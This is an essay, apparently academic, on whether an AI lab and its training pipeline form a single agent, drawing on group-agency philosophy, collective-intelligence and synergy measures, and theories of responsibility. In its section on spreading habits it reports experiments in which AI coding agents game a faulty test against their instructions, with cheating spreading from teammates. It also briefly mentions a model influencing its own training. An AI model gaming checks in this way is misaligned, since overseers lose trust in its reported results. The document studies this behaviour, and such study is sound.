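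In the comments on the forum post, Ryan Carey objects that someone must decide which variables count as a policy before the test can be run. He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as one, and doubts that there is a right answer. Everitt agrees that the method relies on a division of the variables, but replies that repeated interactions can supply a natural one. A lab's successive training runs might be such interactions, and its policy would then be whatever carries over from one run to the next. Kenton, posting as zac_kenton, expects that merging variables would not usually hide the presence of agency but could change the number of agents. For a lab, the number is the open question, since nobody doubts that there is at least one agent.

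In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point to agency in general. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices about where its boundary lies, which variables could cause its actions, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but suggest that one might choose between them by how well they predict and explain.

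This doesn't mean the observer can get any answer they like. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but once the frame is fixed, a measurement can be wrong. In the invented pipeline, predictions based on each of the first three goals could have matched the results, but none did.

The translation between the detailed and the simpler model is more dangerous, because a flexible enough translation can make any simpler model fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation has no limits. They perfectly matched language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) draws a similar conclusion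 about what it takes for a network to carry out a computation.

These results concern neural networks, but the same trick would work on a lab. After every intervention, an observer could say that the lab's goal is now whatever it just did. Jørgensen and colleagues put no general limit on how interventions translate, and think any limits should come from the specific case. In their simulation, they assumed interventions could change only one aspect of a country's preferences. Before experimenting on a lab, the observer could write down its supposed goal and how each change should affect it, and then keep to both.

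### Trying it on a real lab

Teams of automated researchers would be the easiest place to start. Chen and colleagues have compared such teams with and without a shared forum, but they measured performance and did not look for a common goal. An experimenter could start several identical teams, change the reward for one and the instructions for another, and compare each team's behavior with predictions made in advance.

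A lab run by people is much harder to test. Nobody can restart it from the same point, its staff would probably notice the experiment, and few companies would spoil a large training run to answer a question about agency. Jørgensen and colleagues' models also cover only settled states, in which everyone has finished responding to everyone else, and not the learning that comes before. A lab that changes its data, staff and goals every few months may never reach such a state.

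The test also measures only behaviour. A director who personally ordered every correction would produce the same results as a procedure that staff followed without being told. The experimenter would therefore learn more by replacing the director while keeping the records and the stated goal the same. If answer lengths then settled at the new director's preferred length, the goal had probably belonged to the old director.

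## Whether the members' actions explain everything

If a lab's model always settles at the answer length its director prefers, the director's goal explains the result, and we don't need to treat the group as an agent. Critics of group agency think we don't need to do so even when no single person dominates the group. In their view, once we know what each member believed, wanted and did, and which rules and tools the members used, there is nothing left for the group's own beliefs and goals to explain.

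### Acting through other people

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig holds that a group does something when all its members help bring it about. If four people push a car out of a ditch, those four agents account for everything that happens, and there is no need for a fifth agent made up of the four.

Ludwig argues that an institution's announcement expresses the agency of all its members, so institutions are not a counterexample, even though often only one person seems to act. When a press officer announces that a lab has cancelled a model, the lab has announced it, even if most of its staff are asleep. The press officer's words count as the lab's announcement only because the members accept an arrangement that gives those words that status, just as moving the king and a rook together in chess counts as castling only because both players follow the rules that make it so. *Proxy Responsibility*,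 which draws on Ludwig's account, describes a proxy as someone who intentionally acts for a principal, for example because the principal lacks the time or expertise.

This account extends easily to AI labs. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, some people must have measured the model's honesty, others decided it fell short, and the rest of the staff treated the matter as settled. When the K2 team chose its web-heavy data mixture, somebody fitted the curves, somebody prepared the text, and their colleagues trained the model on it.

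Pettit relies on much the same facts as Ludwig. He thinks a group gains a voice when its members let someone speak for them. He concludes that this voice establishes the group's own beliefs and goals, whereas Ludwig thinks it is one way the members act. So the fact that a lab speaks with one voice doesn't favor either view.

Fourie describes a broader objection by Velasquez, who argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, even though the corporation shapes their intentions. In his view, people have real intentions because each has a conscious mind. We can only talk as if a corporation had intentions, either because it behaves rather like a person or because the law requires us to treat it as one. If Velasquez is right, no lab is an agent, and neither is Pettit's bottle-lifting robot. List and Pettit don't require consciousness, so they disagree with him about what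 an agent is, and no discovery about labs would settle that.

### Voting to get a result

Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that members behave strategically, including when they vote, and so control which attitudes their group forms. He is disputing the claim that a group must be an agent in its own right because it can act on attitudes that few or none of its members hold.

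The three reviewers from the discursive dilemma illustrate this. Ruth would release the model, Omar finds it safe but not useful enough, and Jin finds it useful but not safe enough. The lab could use either of two procedures. In the first, the reviewers vote on safety and usefulness, and the results determine whether the lab releases the model. In the second, they vote on the release itself, and if they reject it, they must also withdraw at least one favourable finding to avoid a contradiction.

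| What Omar and Jin care about most | Findings first | Release first |
|---|---|---|
| Answering every question honestly | Release | Hold back |
| Stopping the release | Hold back | Hold back |
| Omar: that the lab calls the model safe. Jin: that the lab calls it useful | Release | Release |
| Omar: stopping the release. Jin: that the lab calls the model useful | Hold back | Release |

If both men mainly want to stop the release and the vote on the findings comes first, Omar says that the model is unsafe and Jin says that it isn't useful, so each finding fails by two votes to one. They might instead care more about the findings, perhaps because Omar ran the safety tests and Jin the usability tests. In that case, if the vote on the release comes first, both vote for it despite opposing it, because rejecting it might prevent the finding each wants.

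In both cases the procedure doesn't affect the release, so the way the lab corrects its contradictions explains nothing. The last row is less favourable to Moen's argument. When Omar and Jin want different kinds of thing, the two procedures again give opposite results, even though both men vote strategically. An individualist can still treat the procedure as one of the circumstances in which people act, like the rules of an auction. But the reviewers' aims alone would no longer be enough to predict the decision.

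In an earlier article, Moen argues that insincere votes can also give a group false beliefs, and that treating the group as an agent doesn't help us explain or predict its behaviour when this happens. Suppose three researchers will switch to a new data mixture only if the data contains no leaked test answers, the lab can afford the switch, and the launch won't be late. All three know that the data contains no leaked answers. One opposes the switch because of its cost and another because of the delay. Neither knows how the others will vote, so to be safe both vote no on every condition, and the lab records that the data contains leaked answers. An observer who assumed that the lab believed what its evidence supported would expect the opposite result, and would have to look at the two researchers' motives to explain the actual one.

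Labs have some protection against this, because anyone who repeats the check for leaked answers can expose the false vote. Strategic behaviour is harder to detect in decisions such as which tests to run. List and Pettit suggest encouraging a culture in which members approve of honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones. For that to work, members must be able to tell who is being honest, and they must mind dishonesty even when it produces a result they like. Shared test logs help only with the first of these conditions.

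The two researchers would also have had no reason to lie if the lab ignored its own findings. The false record guides what the lab does next, as a belief would, and people who act on lies are still agents. A group is unusual in that the liars can be parts of the agent they deceive. Pettit's robot doesn't have this problem, because its camera has no preference about which bottles the robot lifts.

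### When one person decides

If the reviewers all answer honestly, whoever chooses the procedure also chooses the result. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* argues that treating legislatures and parties as agents hides the importance of strategic voting and agenda control, the power to decide what people vote on and when.

A lab's director may have this kind of power over nearly everything, including the reward, the release tests and the choice of reviewers. The lab's judgments would then probably be consistent, and an outsider could predict them well by treating the lab as a single agent. But the predictions would succeed because the director is a single agent.

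Preventing strategic voting can push a group towards one-person rule. Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, for many sets of connected questions, one person must dictate every answer if the procedure always gives complete and consistent answers, responds to the members' views, and leaves nobody able to bring the group closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

The reviewers' questions happen to allow a milder solution, which is to treat anything short of a unanimous yes as a no. The group then judges the model unsafe because of Jin's vote and not useful enough because of Omar's, and neither reviewer could move the group closer to his own views by lying. But one overcautious reviewer can stop every release.

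Even a dominant director depends on the optimizer and the testers to find out how a model behaves. In such a lab, many people and machines would contribute to the beliefs, but the goals would come from one person, so the lab could fairly be described as an individual with a well-equipped staff. An outsider can learn the most from cases where the director and the procedure disagree, such as when a safety test blocks a model that the director badly wants to launch. If the director accepts the result, the decision isn't just one person's wish, but it probably is if the director gets the test changed that afternoon.

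### Whether explanations need the lab

List's main reply to such critics is that we cannot explain what some organisations do without treating them as agents, which gives us a provisional reason to think they are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, answers that a simpler description doesn't show that a further thing exists. She compares talk of group agents to thermodynamics, whose laws describe a gas much more simply than an account of every particle could, but still follow from the statistics of the particles.

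Comparing a group to a gas only partly helps Spiegel, because gases do have temperatures. If a lab's beliefs reduced to its members' beliefs as temperature reduces to the motion of particles, the lab's beliefs would still be real. Spiegel has a better argument against List and Pettit's analogy between a group's members and a person's neurons. We have other reasons to think that individual people have minds, so an account of neurons has something to explain. In her view, the analogy simply assumes that groups have minds too.

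Simplicity doesn't settle the dispute either. Rupert, who thinks Otto merely uses his notebook, has also argued from simplicity against group minds. Sprevak and Statham reply that on any analysis of simplicity, there is no good reason to think explanations in terms of individuals are simpler than those in terms of groups. Their reply removes an objection to explaining a decision at the level of the lab, but it doesn't show that we need such an explanation.

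"OpenAI would not launch a model that deceived its users" explains the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra well, partly because outsiders know so little about what each person wanted. With a full record of the discussions, they might not need that explanation. The K2 team's choice of data mixture needs a lab-level explanation even less. The team made that choice because it trusted its extrapolation more than its small-scale results, and a single researcher could have had the same reason.

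Defenders of group agency can also point out that different people can carry out the same policy, which philosophers call multiple realisability. If everyone who wrote OpenAI's 2025 rule about deception had left before the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an account of individual motives would describe two sets of people separately and leave out the policy that connected them. Likewise, the K2 team could have turned its preference for extrapolated scores into a rule that new researchers or a short program could apply.

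If a lab's policy continues after its staff have been replaced, that is a good reason to include more than individuals in an explanation, but the policy might be a rule rather than evidence of an agent. English has kept much of its grammar while its speakers have all been replaced many times, and nobody thinks English has goals. A defender of the single-agent view would have to show that successive staff also notice when the policy is failing and find new ways to achieve its purpose.

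List and Pettit's remaining reply is that a group's judgment on one question can depend on its members' judgments on many others. Critics accept this but deny that it makes the group irreducible. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* calls the inference invalid. *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan 2017) says it relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention.

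Both lab decisions support the critics here, because someone who predicted either one wrongly could correct the error by asking the people involved more questions. Someone who knew only that two of the three reviewers opposed the release would wrongly predict that the lab would hold the model back. Similarly, someone who asked the K2 researchers only which data mixture they liked best might get the choice wrong if it depended on how far they trusted extrapolation.

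### What an outside predictor would lose

List and Pettit warn that if we look only at individuals, we will miss patterns that help us navigate the social world. Spiegel accepts the practical point but denies that it shows group agents exist. How much an observer would miss by looking only at individuals depends on the decision.

Someone who attributed no beliefs or goals to OpenAI, and followed only its staff, written rules and test results, could have predicted what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra almost as well as someone who did attribute them. The company had a rule that deception could block a launch, and the model had become less honest.

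Treating OpenAI as a single rational agent would have made its release of the flattering GPT-4o update harder to predict. Its written standard discouraged sycophancy and its expert testers were uneasy, so an observer might have expected a delay, but OpenAI released the update anyway. An observer who knew that no release test measured sycophancy, and that the tests people did run looked good, would have been less surprised.

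A lab-level description is most useful when no existing rule covers the situation and the observer doesn't know who will decide. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it needed to go beyond its safety framework. An outsider who assumed that the company wanted both to avoid a serious incident and to release Astra could have predicted that it would strengthen its safeguards and then move towards a launch. An individualist could have made the same prediction by attributing both wishes to a few executives. The two approaches would give different predictions if successors with different priorities replaced those executives. If OpenAI still behaved as before, the former executives' wishes would not explain why.

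### A participant without a vote

Nearly all of this debate is about groups of people, who may misreport their views to get the outcome they want. An optimizer has no vote and no interests, so it can't do this. When the K2 team compared data mixtures, for example, the optimizer had no preference among them that could have distorted the scores. Much of a lab's evidence comes from this part of the system, so the strategic objection is weaker for a lab-pipeline system than for a committee. In this respect the system is more like an individual than a committee is, since a person's neurons don't vote strategically either.

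People can still act strategically before the optimizer starts. If a safety team and a product team each want more weight for their preferred reward, the optimizer will use whatever weights they agree on, even if the agreement was based on exaggerated claims.

The optimizer's lack of interests also makes the whole system look more like people using a tool. The optimizer doesn't accept rules or authorize anyone to speak for it, so on Ludwig's account it contributes to a release as a jack contributes to lifting a car. A defender of group agency can reply that parts of an agent need not be agents. This reply allows for the optimizer to be part of an agent but gives no evidence that it is.

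The defender also can't rely on results that no member wanted. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have been one, since it came from combining rewards that had each looked beneficial. The staff's aims can't explain it without the optimizer, but a collective goal would explain it no better, because the lab as a whole didn't want a flattering model either. Similarly, drivers who all want to get home can cause a traffic jam that serves nobody's purpose. However, if a model in training acts to influence its own training, the system contains a party with separate goals, and the strategic objection regains much of its force.

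### Two alternatives to a single agent

The 2026 forum post about "macroagents" describes something between a single agent and a mere collection of people. A macroagent is a process that optimises for something and has agents among its parts. It also has a memory, which is information that many of these agents share, and mechanisms, which are the rules and structures that govern how they interact. One example is the market, which tends to produce what people will pay for, though most of us would not call it an agent.

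A macroagent can optimise for something different from any sensible average of its members' values. A company, for example, may pursue profit with fewer scruples than most of its employees would have on their own. The post still holds that macroagents are usually not agents themselves, though it allows that an extremely coherent one might be. In human groups and present-day groups of AI systems, most of the agency comes from the members. Little of an ant colony's agency comes from individual ants, because each can do so little by itself.

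A lab fits this description quite well. Its logs and corrected code are memory, its release tests are mechanisms, and its researchers are agents. The optimizer is harder to classify because it isn't an agent, and it changes a model's parameters rather than governing how people interact. The post doesn't define "agent". By List and Pettit's standard, a macroagent with accurate records, a stable goal and the ability to act on both would already be an agent, so part of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

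Spiegel prefers to say that individuals synchronise their intentions, an idea she takes from Tomasello's account of human evolution. People hunting an antelope together have a common goal, and each knows their own role and their partner's, whereas people who run to the same shelter in a storm each have their own goal. As groups grew, conventions replaced personal agreements, so strangers from the same culture could cooperate because each knew what the others would expect. On this view, a norm results from combining many individuals' intentions, and the only intention they must all share is to belong to the group.

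This account explains how a lab's policy can outlast the people who introduced it. New employees learn what counts as a failed safety test and what to do about it, without negotiating with each colleague. The account also suggests a different reading of the discursive dilemma. When the reviewers' votes conflict and a procedure leads to a release that Omar and Jin oppose, List and Pettit see a group forming its own judgment. Spiegel would say that the members have either accepted a result or failed to form a group view.

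Tomasello's evidence comes largely from primates and young children, so it supports the general picture better than any claim about modern companies. Spiegel thinks future research, with help from AI, could in principle describe collective behaviour increasingly in terms of individuals, but she doesn't do this for a real organisation. The optimizer wouldn't prevent such a description of a lab, because the update equation already describes what it does. The AI systems that now do research tasks would be harder to include, since Spiegel's account applies to them only if they have intentions that can be synchronised.

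## Measuring whether the whole does more than its parts

If the critics of group agency are right, a full account of the members leaves nothing for the group itself to explain. Several researchers have tried to measure whether groups have something their members lack, though few were asking about agency and none studied an AI lab. Their measures range from how well a group performs to how much its next move depends on several members at once.

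### A general ability in human groups

People who do well at one mental test tend to do well at others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores, and the next largest for 18%. In a second study of 152 groups, the figures were 44% and 20%.

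The factor also predicted how well the groups in the first study played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across both studies, it correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with the intelligence of its cleverest member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

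Other researchers dispute the result. The original team and its collaborators have repeated it several times, for example in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, where the factor explained 49% of the variation in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated by text. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews the independent attempts, which were less successful. One found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text, and another found that the members' intelligence explained much of the group's.

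In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted their scores better than one. The sample was small, but they also point out that the strongest evidence for a single factor, a pooled analysis of 1,356 groups, covers only the original team's own studies. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined eight samples and found that the single factor's correlation with performance on a further task was 0.26, half the figure from the first study.

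Even the original result would be weak evidence of agency. The experimenters set every task, so the groups needed no goals of their own, and the groups broke up after a few hours. An individualist such as Spiegel could also accept the result, because individual members are the ones who take turns and notice how a colleague feels.

### People and AI on the same task

A lab and its pipeline combine people with software, so experiments on mixed groups seem more relevant here. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

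One set of experiments in the analysis shows how this can happen. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people advised by the AI 69%. When it was to identify birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people advised by the AI 90%. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

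The average has not improved since. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. In the October 2026 results, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

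Most experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 figures. When people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on whether answers were right, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone. When they received explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse. A research team gets feedback after every training run, so it has a better chance to learn when to trust its AI than most participants in these experiments had.

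A group that performs worse than its best member can still be an agent. A badly run company, for example, may do worse than its most capable employee would have done alone, but it can have beliefs and goals. The comparison is also hard to make for a lab, because neither the researchers nor the optimizer could do the job alone, and both analyses leave out tasks that have no individual score for comparison.

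### Information that only the combination holds

Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that a pair outperforms each partner working alone. In information theory, the word has a different meaning that does not require good performance. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes this second meaning as a common standard for deciding when a whole is more than its parts.

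Suppose a lab runs two tests on each new model, and each test is positive half the time, independently of the other. If exactly one test is positive, the lab releases the model to volunteers. If both are positive, the model can skip this stage, and if neither is, it goes back for more training.

| First test | Second test | Release to volunteers? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | No |
| Positive | Negative | Yes |
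| Negative | Positive | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | No |

Someone who has seen neither test result has an even chance of guessing whether there will be a release. Finding out would give them one bit of information, as much as learning the result of a fair coin toss. If they learn only that the first test was positive, the second is still equally likely to go either way, so the chance of a release is still a half and they have gained zero bits. The second result alone also gives zero bits, but the two together determine whether there is a release, so they give one bit.

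In general, the information that two sources A and B give about an outcome Y has four components:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. The information in A alone, I(A; Y), is the redundant part plus the part unique to A. In the example, that sum is zero, and so is the matching sum for B. No component can be negative, so the redundant part and both unique parts are zero, and the synergy is one bit.

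More ordinary rules are harder to analyse. Suppose the lab releases a model only if it passes both a safety test and a usefulness test, again with even and independent odds. Each result alone gives 0.31 bits about the release, and the two together give 0.81. This leaves three equations for four unknowns, so the synergy depends on how one defines redundancy. If the tests have no redundant information, the synergy is 0.19 bits. A common definition sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two single-test figures, here 0.31 bits, which makes the synergy 0.50 bits. Either way there is some synergy, even though the rule is simple enough for a clerk to apply.

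Synergy alone isn't enough for agency. An electronic exclusive-or gate, which switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, has the same full bit of synergy as the volunteer rule. But it has no goal and corrects nothing, and nobody would call it an agent.

Too much reliance on synergy could count against a lab being a single agent. Riedl and Rosas observe that redundancy makes a system robust, while the failure of a single element can destroy synergistic information. Pettit expects a group agent to survive staff changes. A lab where several engineers can each recognise a bad loss curve is more likely to survive them than one where every judgment needs the same two people.

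Riedl and Rosas argue that people working with AI already show synergy in this sense. They cite an experiment in which people answered questions first alone and then with an AI, and improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself. A partnership can solve such questions and still do worse than the AI overall, if the person rejects enough of the AI's correct answers. Riedl and Rosas would count the improvement as synergy even if the AI only drew out something the person half knew. But synergy of that kind doesn't make two parties one agent, since a quizmaster's hint can do the same for a contestant. In the experiment only the person adapted, whereas in a lab the researchers and the model in training each change in response to the other.

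### Who spoke when

The volunteer rule involves a single decision, but a group acts over time. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, borrowed a measure called phi, which neuroscientists had developed to measure consciousness in brains. Whether it does measure consciousness is in dispute, but one can calculate it for any system whose parts change over time. Roughly,

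phi = what the whole's state reveals about its own later state − the sum of what each part's state reveals about that part's later state

A camera sensor with a million light detectors scores zero because no detector affects another. A car company scores higher because a delay in engineering holds up manufacturing and sales.

The first study used 68 groups of four people doing shared tasks. For the groups that met in person, software divided the recordings into fifth-of-a-second intervals and noted who was speaking in each. Engel and Malone calculated phi over a delay of two seconds, which is where phi peaked and is a plausible time for someone to hear a remark and reply. Groups with higher phi also tended to have higher collective intelligence, with a correlation of 0.37, or 0.29 without one extreme group. In a second study, of 999 Wikipedia articles, groups that edited better articles tended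 to have higher phi.

The third study applied the measure to computers sending data over one major internet link. Phi rose over six years, but that doesn't mean the internet was becoming an agent. The measure also doesn't account for what people say, so four people having a lively argument could score as highly as four people carrying out a plan. A lab whose teams constantly react to each other could also score highly, even if the teams have different aims.

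### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked when a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. In the main experiments, ten copies of a language model each named a whole number, and their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

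The game is difficult for agents that all react in the same way. If the target is 60 and ten agents each say 10, the total is 100. If they all drop to 3, the total is 30, and it may keep swinging above and below the target. The agents do better if some keep their number the same while others adjust.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. The first gave the agents only the rules, the second added a personality for each agent, and the third also told them to think about what the others might do. One test compared the group's current error with the individual guesses as predictors of the group's next error. The pooled results showed synergy in every condition. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling many weak results.

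The instruction to think about others made the clearest difference. The recent guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups given this instruction, and agents in those groups also settled more firmly into different roles. Riedl describes these groups as integrated and goal-directed. This fits Jørgensen and colleagues' finding that a one-agent model can become valid when each agent correctly anticipates the other. But the groups told to think about others were not significantly more successful at the game. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the two together did.

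Such a group resembles an agent in that it tracks its error, though only through feedback from the experimenter, and acts to reduce that error. But Riedl had told every member to reach the target, so the group's behavior can be explained without a goal beyond those of its members. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since it arises in very simple systems.

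### A habit that spreads

Members of a group may also behave alike because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such copying, with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

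When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start on Vaid's orders. When the planted honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after that, and 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

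This is an effect of the group, and nobody could have predicted it by testing the agents one at a time. But three of Vaid's results suggest that a team in which 94% of the members cheat is not an agent that has decided to cheat, though it might look like one from outside.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and the record showed the rejections. Still, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in that record went on to cheat. A single agent can also act against its own judgment, but no part of this team treated the conflict between the reviewer's verdicts and the agents' behavior as a problem to resolve.

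The habit also depended on particular agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A group agent's attitudes should survive such a replacement, but this habit mostly disappeared.

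Finally, the networks kept no lasting aim. When they moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Contagion requires only that agents respond to what they see nearby, but a shared point of view also requires a way to bring conflicting considerations together and settle them for the whole group. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) similarly distinguishes contagion from collective decision-making, in which a group combines separate judgments into one choice.

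The difference could be hard to see in a lab. Suppose five teams all rely on a flawed benchmark because each has seen the others use it. An outsider might say that the lab believes in the benchmark, and could test this by showing the flaw to just one team. If the lab has a procedure for withdrawing bad tests, all five teams should stop using the benchmark, including the four that never saw the evidence. If the teams are only copying each other, the other four will probably keep using it until enough of the teams they copy have stopped.

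Warnings can spread too. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. So a fall in bad behaviour is no better evidence of unity than a rise, unless we know what caused it.

### What a lab would have to record

To calculate phi, Engel and Malone needed a description of each part's state at each moment and a time delay. Two of Riedl's tests also need a signal for the group as a whole. To support all these measurements, a lab's records would have to include:

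- what each person, AI agent and program reported or recommended, and when, if possible before they saw one another's answers;
- what each of them had read by then, because otherwise an analyst can't tell copying from independent agreement;
- a signal for the whole system, such as the gap between a model's test results and its target, or the settings chosen for the next run;
- which model each AI agent runs on.

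The last item matters because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Liu (2026) warns in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that adding agents does not add independent judgments when their errors are correlated. Approval of a release by five AI reviewers may therefore be little more informative than approval by one.

K2-Horizon's published logs cover only part of this list. They give the loss at every update but don't record who argued for which data mixture or what each person had seen beforehand, so they would be much more useful for measuring the fast loop than the slow one. The delay also matters, because an analyst who compared the system's state from one update to the next would detect the optimizer's effects but almost none of the researchers', who may take days to respond to a result. As Riedl and Rosas say, the theory does not determine the choice of parts,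 target or timescale, so the analyst has to justify each one.

A lab also makes too few large decisions. Ten yes-or-no indicators can occur in 1,024 combinations. If a lab has made 50 release decisions, each with a different combination, the combination "predicts" every decision perfectly, even if the lab decided by tossing a coin. The analyst would report a lot of synergy where there was none. Riedl reduced this problem by sorting each guess into one of two levels, looking mainly at pairs and triplets of agents, and comparing the results with data shuffled to remove any real coordination. Even then, it took hundreds of groups to get a clear result. A lab could start with choices it makes many times a week, such as which small experiment to run next, or with its teams of AI agents, whose messages are already saved.

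## What follows for responsibility

If a lab and its pipeline formed a single agent, that agent would not automatically deserve blame when one of its models caused harm. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives the example of a dog that dirties a carpet. The dog acts on beliefs and desires of some kind, and its owner may be annoyed, but most people don't think the dog is guilty, because it can't understand moral matters. The same is true of Pettit's bottle-lifting robot if it breaks a vase.

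In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit add three conditions that make an agent responsible for what it does:

- The agent faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge its options by normative standards, meaning standards of what it ought to do.
- It has the control to choose between the options.

In *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, Piovarchy (2023) applies these conditions to Volkswagen, which broke emissions laws. The company meets all three because the extra pollution harmed other people, it had access to evidence of that harm, and nobody forced it to break the law.

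### Which parts of a lab meet the conditions

None of these philosophers applies the conditions to an AI lab, but a decision to release a model shows how they might work. The people in the slow loop face this choice, which is morally significant if the model could harm its users. The optimizer also selects some parameters over others, but it can't recognise any of them as wrong.

Judging the options requires standards and evidence, which come from different parts of the system. People supply the standards, partly through documents such as a model specification. List observes that many organisations have ethics committees and compliance departments, which help them make moral judgments as organisations. Most of the evidence comes from the pipeline, since staff can't tell whether a model deceives its users until somebody tests it. List requires only reasonable access to the relevant information,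 so a lab can't excuse itself by skipping an obvious test. For example, testers' unease about the flattering GPT-4o update gave OpenAI a reason to run further tests.

Staff have most of the control, because they can stop a run, change a reward or restore an earlier checkpoint. They can't predict everything a released model will do, but List doubts that unpredictability alone absolves the manufacturer.

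On this analysis, a lab could be responsible even if the optimizer is only a tool. A driver needs a speedometer and brakes to monitor and control the car's speed, but only the driver is to blame for speeding. Similarly, the pipeline could give a company evidence and control while its staff provide all of its moral judgment.

### A company that cannot consider the harm

List and Pettit's conditions seem to excuse some of the worst offenders. Piovarchy imagines a company, ACME, whose founders gave it rules that stop it from considering any reason to protect the environment at the expense of profit. ACME cuts down a rainforest and pollutes the villagers' water. Its rules left it unable to judge the harm properly or choose to avoid it, so by List and Pettit's conditions it is not responsible. Yet most of us would be no less angry with ACME if we learned that it could not count the villagers'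 suffering as a reason to stop.

One could blame the founders, or blame ACME for some earlier decision that left it in this state. Piovarchy replies that the villagers are blaming ACME for poisoning their water, not for having bad rules. Someone who takes heroin once, knowing the risk of addiction, is not fully to blame for every wrong the addiction later leads to.

Piovarchy's alternative, attributionism, makes a group responsible for actions that reflect its own evaluative judgments. On this view, ACME is to blame, even if it could not have done otherwise, because it treats the villagers' suffering as no reason to act differently. He accepts that some readers will not share his intuition about the case.

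A lab would resemble ACME if its release rules allowed staff to consider only benchmark scores and launch dates. List and Pettit's conditions might excuse the lab because of those rules, while attributionism would blame it for what the rules express. A reward that gives no weight to honesty is harder to interpret, because it might reflect a judgment that honesty doesn't matter or only an oversight. If the lab changed the reward as soon as somebody pointed out the problem, it was probably an oversight.

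### Goals that someone else installed

List argues that AI systems could be responsible too, if they met conditions like these. He compares their designers to parents, who help shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, can take responsibility for its actions.

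The main difficulty is that a company may be able to reason about right and wrong only because its members can, and an AI system has no members. List replies that other mechanisms could produce the same ability, though he did not claim in 2021 that any AI system had it. A lab-pipeline system avoids this difficulty as long as it has human members.

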